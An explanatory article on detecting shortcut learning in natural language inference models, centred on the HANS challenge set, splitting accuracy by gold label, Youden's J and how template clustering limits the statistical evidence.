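# Splitting accuracy by correct label to detect shortcuts in natural language inference

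## Natural language inference, shortcuts and what one accuracy figure hides

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another sentence, the hypothesis, true. If the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", the answer is yes. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the answer is no, because the judge paid the actor. The two premises contain the same words in a different order.

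*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) begins with these two examples because a very crude rule gets the first right and the second wrong. The rule answers yes whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, ignoring who did what to whom. Someone who saw a program answer only examples like the first could not tell whether it had worked out the meaning or matched the words, however many such examples they saw.

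### The task and its labels

Most NLI data come with three labels instead of a yes and a no. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, describe how they built the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), the first large collection in English. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Their instructions included a worked example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

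- "There are animals outdoors" is an **entailment**. It has to be true if the premise is.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is **neutral**. It may be true, but the premise leaves it open.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a **contradiction**, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

The gold label is the answer counted as correct when researchers score a model. For the test portion of SNLI, four people besides the writer labelled each pair, and a label became gold if at least three of the five chose it. All five agreed on 58% of the pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three people chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is "neutral".

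Gold labels are therefore judgments, and some are doubtful. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 of the "errors" that a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, made on a later corpus and found some ambiguity in every one. Such ambiguity matters when two models differ by a point or two, but it cannot explain a gap of ninety points, the size at issue here.

That later corpus is the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) present in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of English, ranging from telephone calls to travel guides, and uses the same three labels. MNLI was one of the standard benchmarks for language models for some years, but has since become less popular. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3 was the only major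 large language model whose release paper reported an NLI score.

Researchers who care only about entailment often merge the other two labels, "neutral" and "contradiction", into "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues did so because many of their pairs don't clearly fit either label. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral". But someone who says that the judge helped the actor normally implies that the actor did not help the judge, which suggests "contradiction". The hypothesis does not follow under either reading, so the pair counts as "non-entailment".

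### Why an ordinary test set misses the rule

Word matching is an example of a shortcut, a decision rule that is often right on ordinary data but is not a valid way to do the task. McCoy and colleagues call this a "heuristic". The surface feature that triggers a shortcut is its cue. For word matching, the cue is that every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

A large test set usually doesn't catch a model that works like this, because researchers commonly collect one body of data and split it at random into training and test sets. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), Linzen points out that any correlation in the training set will then hold nearly as well in the test set. For example, crowdworkers who need a contradiction often just insert "not", so hypotheses containing "not" tend to be labelled "contradiction". A model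 that learns this correlation scores higher on the test, but it would still wrongly label "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping" a contradiction, when the first entails the second.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the same thing with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were larger and always sat at the top right or bottom left, while the moons sat in the other two corners. The network could therefore solve the problem by using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. All three rules work equally well on new pictures of the same kind, so more of these pictures would never show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network did no better than chance, because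 it had relied on position.

A model can label every hypothesis that uses only words from the premise as "entailment" and lose almost no accuracy on MNLI. In the 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 such hypotheses for which that label was right and 261 for which it was wrong. The rule is therefore right 89% of the time it applies, which is better than the 84% overall MNLI accuracy of BERT, a Google language model and the strongest they tested. A test set of 20,000 pairs with the same mix would contain about 13 counterexamples, and getting them all wrong would lower a model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

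The 261 counterexamples may not teach a model much. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could label those correctly by using a second shortcut based on negation.

Models newer than those of 2019 can still rely on shortcuts that their accuracy scores don't reveal. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied language-model judges, which read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that went wrong. Judges fine-tuned on one benchmark's labels scored between 99.7% and 100%, but in 310 of the 311 logs the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the faulty step. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after that step and left the error where it was, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. Three models without that fine-tuning lost at most 9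 points on the same altered logs, so the added text was not especially confusing in itself.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, reports a similar drop in a fake-news detector's F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1. The detector scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the same source. On articles about other topics it scored 0.689, even after Verma evened out the share of fake articles.

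Testing on another data set can expose a shortcut, but only if that data set does not share it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examines this for question answering by training new models on the data sets that usually serve as the outside test and measuring how far accuracy drops once known shortcuts stop working. For models trained on two of these, TriviaQA and SearchQA, the drop was about five times as large as for a model trained on SQuAD, the usual training set. A shortcut can even raise a model's score on such an outside test. Testers need data on which the suspected shortcut gives wrong answers, and they generally have to build it on purpose.

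### Models that never see the premise

Doubts about NLI scores predate the example of the judge and the actor. In 2018 several groups independently trained models on the hypotheses alone, although nobody can do the task properly without the premises. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports beating the most-common-label score on six of ten data sets. This kind of model is now called a "hypothesis-only baseline".

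Much of the explanation lies in how people write sentences on request. They can quickly produce a neutral sentence by adding a purpose, or an entailment by replacing a specific word with a general one. Gururangan and colleagues note that the example in the SNLI instructions does both, using "animals" and "outdoors" for the entailment and "to catch a stick" for the neutral sentence, and they suspect that it primed the workers.

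Language models show the same habits as human annotators, but more strongly. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the SNLI instructions, and hypothesis-only classifiers labeled 86% to 96% of the resulting examples correctly. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions. The *BenchMarker* (2026) toolkit applies a similar test to multiple-choice exams by having three language models answer from the choices alone.

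A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could do well on a data set without the premise, but not whether a model given both sentences actually ignores one. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that a simple model could solve, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so in only 42%, so the "they don't" of the title is somewhat too strong. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and data sets, found that models given the full input may still rely on part of it, depending on the task and the data.

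A low hypothesis-only score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added a code for the correct label to SNLI, with half of it in the premise and half in the hypothesis. The code is useless to a model given only one of the sentences, but it lets a model given both score 100% without any inference.

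Word overlap is one such cue, and a hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect it because it depends on both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, "entailment" is the correct label for roughly 96% of pairs with complete overlap. To find out whether a model relies on this cue, one has to look at its answers on pairs where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it.

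### Splitting accuracy by gold label

Overall accuracy is an average over examples where a shortcut works and examples where it does not. Gururangan and colleagues had already measured accuracy on the two groups separately. The best of the three models they retrained got 86.5% of SNLI right. It got 93.4% on the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier could solve and 72.7% on the rest.

For word matching there is a simpler way to divide the examples. Suppose that a test set contains 200 pairs, every one with complete word overlap, and that the gold label is "entailment" for half of them and "non-entailment" for the other half. A program that only matches words will produce these counts:

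| | Answer: "entailment" | Answer: "non-entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| **Gold label: entailment** | 100 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| **Gold label: non-entailment** | 100 (wrong) | 0 (right) |

Entailment accuracy is the share of the upper row that is right, here 100 out of 100. Non-entailment accuracy is the same share for the lower row, here 0 out of 100. Overall accuracy is 50%, the same as for a program that answers by coin toss, though that program would get about half of each row right. The overall figure therefore hides the difference between a program that guesses at random and one that always follows a rule.

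A recent case shows how much splitting accuracy by correct label can reveal. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a model to detect fake news in Urdu on a corpus whose fake articles averaged 117 words and whose real ones averaged 35. The model scored an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from that corpus. On a second corpus of 6,711 fake and 6,677 real articles, where both kinds averaged 160 words or more, it labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles fake. Its overall accuracy was about 50%, but it must have been right on over 99% of the fake articles and fewer than 1% of the real ones.

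Haroon's explanation is that the model had learned to treat long articles as fake, and now every article was long. The counts fit that explanation, but they would fit equally well if the model tended to answer "fake" to unfamiliar text of any length.

The same doubt applies to NLI. McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 pairs on which word matching and two narrower versions of it always predict "entailment". The four models they tested did very well on pairs where that label was correct and, for the most part, very badly on the rest. McCoy and colleagues call this behaviour "consistent with" the shortcuts. That caution is justified, because a model with a general leaning towards "entailment" would produce the same two accuracies, and a model that never learned how passives work might too. When does high accuracy on entailment pairs alongside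 low accuracy on non-entailment pairs show that a model relies on a shortcut, and what other evidence is needed to rule out the alternatives?

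## How HANS makes a shortcut predict one answer throughout

Ordinary data collection rarely produces pairs on which word matching fails, so McCoy and colleagues generated them. At least one of three suspected shortcuts applies to each pair in HANS, and it gives the wrong answer on exactly half of the pairs. All three shortcuts predict "entailment", but they differ in how much of the premise's structure the hypothesis must keep for them to apply.

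### Three shortcuts, one inside another

The loosest shortcut is lexical overlap, the word matching in the example of the judge and the actor. Under this shortcut, a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, in any order. Under the subsequence shortcut, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The constituent shortcut also requires the run to be a complete grammatical unit, called a constituent. Linguists draw a sentence as a tree in which words join into phrases and phrases into clauses, and a constituent is all the words under one branching point. In "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", the words "the actor slept" are a constituent because they are a whole clause. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but are not a constituent, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near" and the senator is the one who danced.

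Each shortcut is sometimes right and sometimes wrong:

| Shortcut | Gold label "entailment" | Gold label "non-entailment" |
|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| **Subsequence** | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
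| **Constituent** | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The shortcuts are nested because every constituent of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and every such run uses only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap shortcut will therefore answer "entailment" in all three rows, while the constituent shortcut alone leads to that answer only in the third.

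### Why these three were suspects

All three shortcuts usually give the correct label on the MNLI examples they apply to. McCoy and colleagues' counts for the training set are cumulative, so the lexical overlap row below includes the other two. The last column shows how many counterexamples fall under each shortcut but no narrower one, calculated by subtracting one row from the next.

| Shortcut | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Contradicting pairs outside the narrower shortcuts |
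|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | 2,158 | 261 | 189 |
| **Subsequence** | 1,274 | 72 | 14 |
| **Constituent** | 1,004 | 58 | 58 |

The two narrower shortcuts are right about 95% of the time, compared with 89% for lexical overlap. Only 14 of the nearly 400,000 training pairs are like the "The lawyer danced" example above, where the hypothesis is a run of words from the premise but is not a constituent of it and does not follow from it.

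In *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, a pilot study for HANS, McCoy and Linzen (2018) had already thought it very unlikely that untrained annotators who need a false sentence would come up with one of this kind. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest that the other side of the imbalance arises because workers who need a true sentence can save effort by reusing the premise's words.

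A second shortcut based on negation would account for about half of the 261 counterexamples, and there is evidence from the pilot study that models use such a shortcut. McCoy and Linzen tested five models on 88 pairs such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes". The models got between 3% and 24% right, and most of their correct answers were on pairs with a negation word, such as the "no" in this example, which doesn't affect whether anyone heard the tapes. After the researchers deleted the negation words, no model got more than 3% right.

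McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the remaining counterexamples were probably too rare to keep a model from learning the shortcuts, but this turned out to be partly wrong. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) removed the non-entailed pairs with the highest overlap from MNLI before training. Accuracy on HANS fell sharply, but it held up when they removed the same number of pairs at random, so pre-trained models learn something from the few counterexamples. Tu and colleagues also count 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap where the HANS paper has 261, perhaps because the two groups split text into words differently. By either count, such pairs make up fewer than two in a thousand MNLI pairs.

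Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, seem to contradict this, since they found that removing such pairs made little difference. But they removed the pairs only from a second round of training, after their models had already been trained on them in the first.

The second reason to suspect that models use these shortcuts was their design. A model that treats a sentence as a bag of words can rely only on word overlap. One that processes words in sequence might rely on runs of neighbouring words, and one that uses a parse tree might rely on constituents. McCoy and colleagues tested one model of each type, plus BERT.

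### Templates and controls

The researchers generated HANS from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for words. One template pairs "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". Each shortcut has five templates where it is right and five where it is wrong, and each template supplies 1,000 pairs. That makes 10,000 pairs per shortcut and 30,000 in all, half with each gold label. Most templates have variants, for example with a phrase attached to the object instead of the subject.

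Three controls close off other routes to the right answer, or other excuses for the wrong one:

- **Plausibility.** If HANS paired "The student read the book" with "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis because books do not read, without looking at the premise. The core vocabulary therefore consists of nouns that can plausibly be the subject of every verb and the object of every verb that takes one. Where a template needed further words, the researchers picked them by hand.
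- **Verb frames.** To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a model has to know that a whole clause can follow "believed". It would be unfair to expect this of a model that had only met phrases like "I believed the man". Every verb in HANS appears at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction that its template needs.
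- **Separate sets.** In the lexical overlap pairs, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of the premise, and in the subsequence pairs it is never a constituent. Without this rule, a wrong answer on a lexical overlap pair might come from one of the narrower shortcuts.

The entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS still differ grammatically despite the controls, and how closely they match depends on the shortcut. The constituent templates match most closely. Their label often depends on a single kind of word, such as "because" in an entailed pair and "unless" in a non-entailed one. The same is true of "and" versus "or" and "certainly" versus "probably". Four of the five lexical overlap constructions, including the passive, occur in both halves.

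The subsequence templates match worst. The entailed ones use easy material such as adjectives and conjunctions ("Happy professors mentioned the lawyer"). Three of the five non-entailed ones are garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong first reading that they then have to undo:

- The managers heard the secretary resigned. → The managers heard the secretary.
- The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office.
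- Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. → The actors presented the doctors.

None of the entailed constructions is of this type. For these pairs, one of a model's two accuracies is measured on hard sentences where the shortcut fails, and the other on easy sentences where it works.

### Every pair contains the cue

In all 30,000 HANS pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The lexical overlap shortcut therefore predicts "entailment" for every pair, and it is right exactly when the gold label is "entailment". Splitting the pairs by gold label thus also splits them by whether the shortcut is right. This split requires only the gold labels, whereas on SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues had to train a separate classifier to find out which examples a shortcut could solve.

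Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the logic as a test of sufficiency. The cue, word overlap, stays the same while the gold label changes, which shows whether the cue alone is enough to make a model answer "entailment". The drawback, they point out, is that something else must change for the label to change, and a model's score then depends on how well it handles that change. To get the HANS pairs right, it has to correctly interpret passives and words like "probably", both of which are rare in MNLI.

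Joshi and colleagues report that a large version of RoBERTa got 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 93.6% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words came from the premise. They take the difference as a warning that unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the low HANS scores.

Their two sets differ in overlap as well as grammar, and the overlap may matter more than it seems. Rajaee and colleagues sorted SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise, then tested models trained on MNLI. When at least 80% of the words appeared in the premise, but not all, BERT got 83% of the non-entailed pairs right. When all of them did, as is always the case in HANS, it got 13% of the non-entailed pairs right and 99.7% of the entailed pairs. The gap in accuracy between the two labels therefore also appears in sentences that crowdworkers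 wrote without HANS templates. However, almost all SNLI pairs with complete overlap are entailed, so mislabelled pairs could make up a fair share of the few labelled non-entailed.

A model could do badly on HANS and still do well on pairs in which just one word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise. HANS also has no pairs without the cue, so it does not test how a model would label the same constructions if the words did not match.

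### From three answers to two

Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, while HANS has two. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest score and counted both "contradiction" and "neutral" as "non-entailment", because many pairs fit either label.

The boundary between contradiction and neutral also seems blurred in datasets other than HANS. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, analysed SNLI and MNLI pairs that were each labelled by 100 people. If people separate two labels cleanly, pairs with many votes for one have few for the other, and the two counts have a strong negative correlation. In SNLI, the correlation was −0.73 between entailment and contradiction, but only −0.08 between contradiction and neutral. In MNLI, the two correlations were closer, at −0.50 and −0.37. Merging contradiction and neutral,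 as HANS does, does not remove every disagreement, since Chen and colleagues also found that the majority label often moved between entailment and neutral when more people voted.

The HANS researchers tried two other ways of getting from three labels to two. One was to add the scores for "contradiction" and "neutral" and compare the sum with the score for "entailment". Suppose a model gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction. Choosing the label with the highest score gives "entailment", but adding the scores gives "non-entailment", by 60% to 40%. The two methods can disagree only when no label has more than half. The models almost always gave more than half to one label, so the choice of method made little difference.

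The other method was to merge the MNLI labels before training. The largest change was a drop in BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, from 16% to 4%. Entailment accuracy stayed at 93% or higher for every model and shortcut.

Merging neutral and contradiction into one label also makes non-entailed pairs slightly easier to get right. A program that picks one of the three original labels at random will get two thirds of the non-entailed pairs right, but only one third of the entailed ones. The models mostly predicted entailment, so the merging cannot have caused their low accuracy on non-entailed pairs.

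### Whether the non-entailed half is simply harder

McCoy and colleagues had people label a sample of HANS, because a gap between the two accuracies would mean little if people showed it too. They divided the set into 114 categories, one for each variant of a template and each key word in it, and took 20 pairs from each category. Each of 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled 57 of these pairs and 10 control pairs. The 95 workers whose answers they kept averaged 76% accuracy, with 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the non-entailed ones. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%.

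The researchers excluded the other 105 workers, more than half, for getting at least one control wrong. This rule is strict, because someone who gets one pair in twenty wrong has a 40% chance of failing it. The excluded workers spent 4.2 seconds on each pair, compared with 8.9 seconds for the rest, so many of them were probably rushing.

Whether the exclusions could have produced the even result depends on the controls. In five of the ten, the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis negated the premise, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The doctor did not see the lawyer". A person who only matched words would pass all ten, because "did", "not" and "see" are missing from the premise. The exclusions therefore did not remove people who relied on overlap, and such people would have pulled non-entailment accuracy far below 77%. But anyone who always gave the same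 answer would fail, so the exclusions did remove people with the most extreme response preferences. The paper does not report the discarded workers' accuracy on the two halves.

The low human average on HANS is less worrying than it looks, because a good part of the gap between it and human accuracy on MNLI may come from the scoring. McCoy and colleagues compare their 76% with a human score of 92% on MNLI and conclude that HANS is harder for people. Their 76% is an average over individuals, while the 92%, from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), is based on the majority vote of five people on each pair. Nangia and Bowman also used a different platform and gave their workers 20 practice examples. If five people are each right 76% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 91% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the same difficult pairs, so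 voting would help less than that.

The linguists' 97% accuracy is the better evidence that the gold labels are sound. The paper does not split that figure by label, but if about half of their pairs were non-entailed and all their mistakes were on those pairs, they would still have labeled about 94% of them correctly.

The remaining problem is that some labels are open to dispute. People may disagree over whether the pair in which the judge helped the actor is "neutral" or "contradiction", but this is harmless because HANS merges those two labels. A dispute over whether the hypothesis follows from the premise would matter more. Min and colleagues give an example from pairs they made by swapping subject and object: if the buyer met the seller, the seller very likely met the buyer. The verbs "mentioned" and "visited" don't cause this problem.

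The garden-path sentences are the most doubtful. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people on the same three types. Participants read each sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, then had five seconds to answer a yes-or-no question. Accuracy was 30% on sentences like the one about the secretary who resigned, 42% on those like the one about the senators paid in the office, and 13% on those like the one about the actors who presented. Participants could not look back, and late answers counted as wrong, so these figures overstate how hard the sentences are to understand when read on paper.

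The garden path only partly explains the 13% accuracy. One question asked whether the man hunted the deer in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". When Amouyal and colleagues reordered sentences of this type to remove the ambiguity, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", accuracy rose only to 19%. Most people apparently infer that the man was hunting that deer, which is reasonable, though the sentence does not establish it. HANS may encourage such guesses because its plausibility control makes every noun a sensible object for the verb before it.

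People could average 77% on the fifteen non-entailed constructions while getting only 30% on the three garden-path ones, if they got about 89% on the other twelve and all fifteen count equally. A model's errors on those three constructions are therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut than errors on a pair like "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which has no misleading first reading to undo.

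## What the two accuracies imply about a model's strategy

A model's two accuracies determine how often it answers "entailment" and how much its answers depend on the correct label. They also rule out only some explanations of a low score. Here, a_E is entailment accuracy and a_N is non-entailment accuracy. A pair such as (97, 12), BERT's result on HANS averaged over the three shortcuts, gives both in percent, entailment first.

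### Overall accuracy, the rate of "entailment" answers and J

Suppose that a share p of the test pairs are entailed. Then:

- overall accuracy = p × a_E + (1 − p) × a_N
- rate of answering "entailment" = p × a_E + (1 − p) × (1 − a_N)

The second formula adds the correct "entailment" answers to the wrong ones. Half of the examples in HANS are labeled "entailment", so BERT's overall accuracy is about 55%, and it answers "entailment" about 93% of the time.

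Youden's J, defined as J = a_E + a_N − 1, is also useful. It equals a_E − (1 − a_N), so it measures how much more often a model answers "entailment" when the gold label is entailment than when it is not. J is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the gold label. For BERT on HANS, it is 0.09.

Unlike J, overall accuracy depends on the mix of labels. Of the MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, 89% are labeled entailment. On a test with that mix, word matching would score 89% with a J of 0, while a model that got 80% of each label right would score 80% with a J of 0.6.

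Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing the language models that grade other models' output. They also recommend the plain average of the two accuracies, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks models identically. They prefer one number to two because one grader may be better on one label and another grader on the other. For detecting a shortcut, though, a single number loses too much. These four strategies all have the same J and, on a balanced test, the same overall accuracy:

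| Strategy | a_E | a_N | Overall accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always "entailment"** | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| **Coin toss** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| **Random choice among three labels, two of them then merged** | 33% | 67% | 50% | 0 |
| **Always "non-entailment"** | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

A model that answers "entailment" at a fixed rate r, whatever the correct label, gets r of the entailed pairs right and 1 − r of the others, so its two accuracies add up to 100%. Chance accuracy on each half of the test therefore depends on r. McCoy and colleagues put it at 50%, which is correct for a coin toss. A random choice among three labels would get 67% of the non-entailed pairs right, and BERT's 12% is even further below that.

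### Why an accuracy near zero is more informative than 50%

A model that guesses evenly between the two labels will get about half the pairs right, so a model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be following a consistent strategy.

Psychologists use this reasoning to detect people who fake a disability. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains that someone with real memory loss will score about 50% on two-choice questions, so a much lower score suggests that the person is avoiding the right answers. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* describes an examinee who got ten two-choice questions about sums of coins wrong in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening by guessing.

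A program that guesses by tossing a coin is less likely to score far below 50% when there are more questions. On 100 non-entailed pairs, the probability that it gets five or fewer right is about 6 in 10²³.

The comparison with faking is limited because the correct option in a test for faking changes from question to question, so a person has to know it to miss it every time. In the non-entailed half of HANS, the correct answer is always "non-entailment", so a program that prints "entailment" without reading anything will get 0%. A score near zero therefore shows that the model consistently answers "entailment", but not why it does.

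The real counterpart of the faking examinee would be a model that scores well below 50% on the two halves combined, and so has a negative J. A simple bug, such as code that swaps the two labels, could cause this. People may also score below chance without intending to. *Concerns about cognitive performance at chance level* (Jost, 2021) discusses an experiment on mentally rotating shapes in which participants identified an average of 17.4 of 40 shapes correctly, when guessing would give 20. Jost suspects that participants misunderstood the task.

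A score of 50% is harder to interpret because many things can produce it. Orthey and colleagues studied 73 people who pretended to be red-green colour-blind by deliberately mixing right and wrong answers. In the standard version of the test, the number of right answers did not distinguish them from simulated guessers. A language model could likewise score 50% without guessing, by getting every pair right in half the constructions and every pair wrong in the rest.

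### How much evidence a few templates provide

The figure of 6 in 10²³ assumes that the 100 pairs are independent, but pairs from the same template are not. A model that fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" will probably fail again when the nouns are "senators" and "artist". If the 100 pairs come from five templates and the model treats all pairs from a template alike, there are only five independent observations, and guessing by coin flip would get all five wrong once in 32 tries.

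Most tests fall between these extremes. The standard statistical correction, explained in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), is to divide the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. With 25 items per template and a correlation of only 0.1, a test provides as much information as one with 29% as many independent items.

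The correction is large for HANS because it has 1,000 pairs per construction. McCoy and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy on the fifteen non-entailed constructions ranges from 0% to 50%. That spread implies a correlation of about 0.23 between results on pairs from the same construction, so the 15,000 non-entailed pairs carry about as much information as 65 independent ones. This raises the standard error of BERT's 12% accuracy from 0.3 to about 4 percentage points.

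Even if each construction counts only once, the results still suggest that BERT is not guessing evenly. It scores below 50% on fourteen of the fifteen constructions, and a coin would do that badly only about once in 2,000 tries. That probability is far larger than 6 in 10²³, however. Small differences between models on HANS call for particular caution, because *GYROval* (2026) notes that the usual error estimates for grouped data are too small when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

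Generating more sentences from the same templates would hardly make the accuracies more precise. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) analysed a test with 20 school maths problems from each of 100 templates. Differences between templates made up 93% of the variance that determines the error in a model's score. Going from 10 to 20 problems per template reduced the standard error by only 3%, while halving the standard error would take about 400 templates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises researchers to report the number of groups of related questions as well as the total number of questions. In one reading-comprehension test, accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error.

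The correction applies to claims about non-entailed sentences with complete word overlap in general. No correction is needed to measure how BERT does on just these fifteen constructions, for which 1,000 pairs each are plenty.

### A mixture of inference and a fallback answer

A simple model of behaviour turns the two accuracies into an estimate of ability and an estimate of preference. Suppose that a language model works out the right answer on a share s of the pairs, equally often for both labels. On the rest it has a fallback, which is to answer "entailment" with probability g. Then:

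- a_E = s + (1 − s) × g
- a_N = s + (1 − s) × (1 − g)

Adding the two lines gives a_E + a_N = 1 + s, so s = a_E + a_N − 1 = J. The model's wrong answers on non-entailed pairs all come from the fallback, so 1 − a_N = (1 − s) × g. Substituting J for s gives g = (1 − a_N)/(1 − J) when J < 1. If J = 1, the model is always right and never uses the fallback, so g can't be determined.

Three models with the same overall accuracy on a balanced test can then look like this:

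| a_E | a_N | Overall accuracy | s | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 41% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 41% | 99% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.02 |

All three models work out the answer on 40% of the pairs. On the other 60%, one almost always answers "entailment", one picks either label with equal probability, and one almost never answers "entailment".

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports a case very close to the bottom row. Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, had to judge whether English words were palindromes. It got 43.0% of the palindromes right and 96.5% of the other words. With "yes" in place of "entailment", s is about 0.40 and g about 0.06. Nearly all of the model's errors were palindromes it rejected, but its overall accuracy of 69.75% looks like that of a model that makes errors at random, as the paper points out.

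Memory researchers have long used the same equations. In a typical experiment, people study some words and then say whether each word in a longer list is old or new. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* (Güsten, Berron and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard "two-high-threshold model", in which a person either recognises an item for certain or guesses. *‘Forget me (not)?’* applies this model to items that people had been told to remember, to forget, or nothing about, and estimates the probability of guessing "old" as between 0.34 and 0.38.

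The assumption that s is the same for both labels is the weak point. Memory researchers often make this assumption because two accuracies cannot determine three unknowns. *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables* sets out the general version of their model, which has a separate probability of recognising each kind of item. HANS also requires separate probabilities, because its non-entailed subsequence pairs are much harder to read than its entailed ones.

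Without the assumption, the result (99, 41) is compatible with any g from 0.59 to 0.99. If g is 0.59, the model recognises 98% of the entailed pairs and none of the non-entailed pairs. If g is 0.99, it recognises none of the entailed pairs and 40% of the non-entailed pairs. For BERT's result (97, 12), g must be between 0.88 and 0.97. The fallback alone gets a share 1 − g of the non-entailed pairs right, so a_N is at least 1 − g. When a_N is close to zero, g must therefore be close to 1, however ability is divided between the labels.

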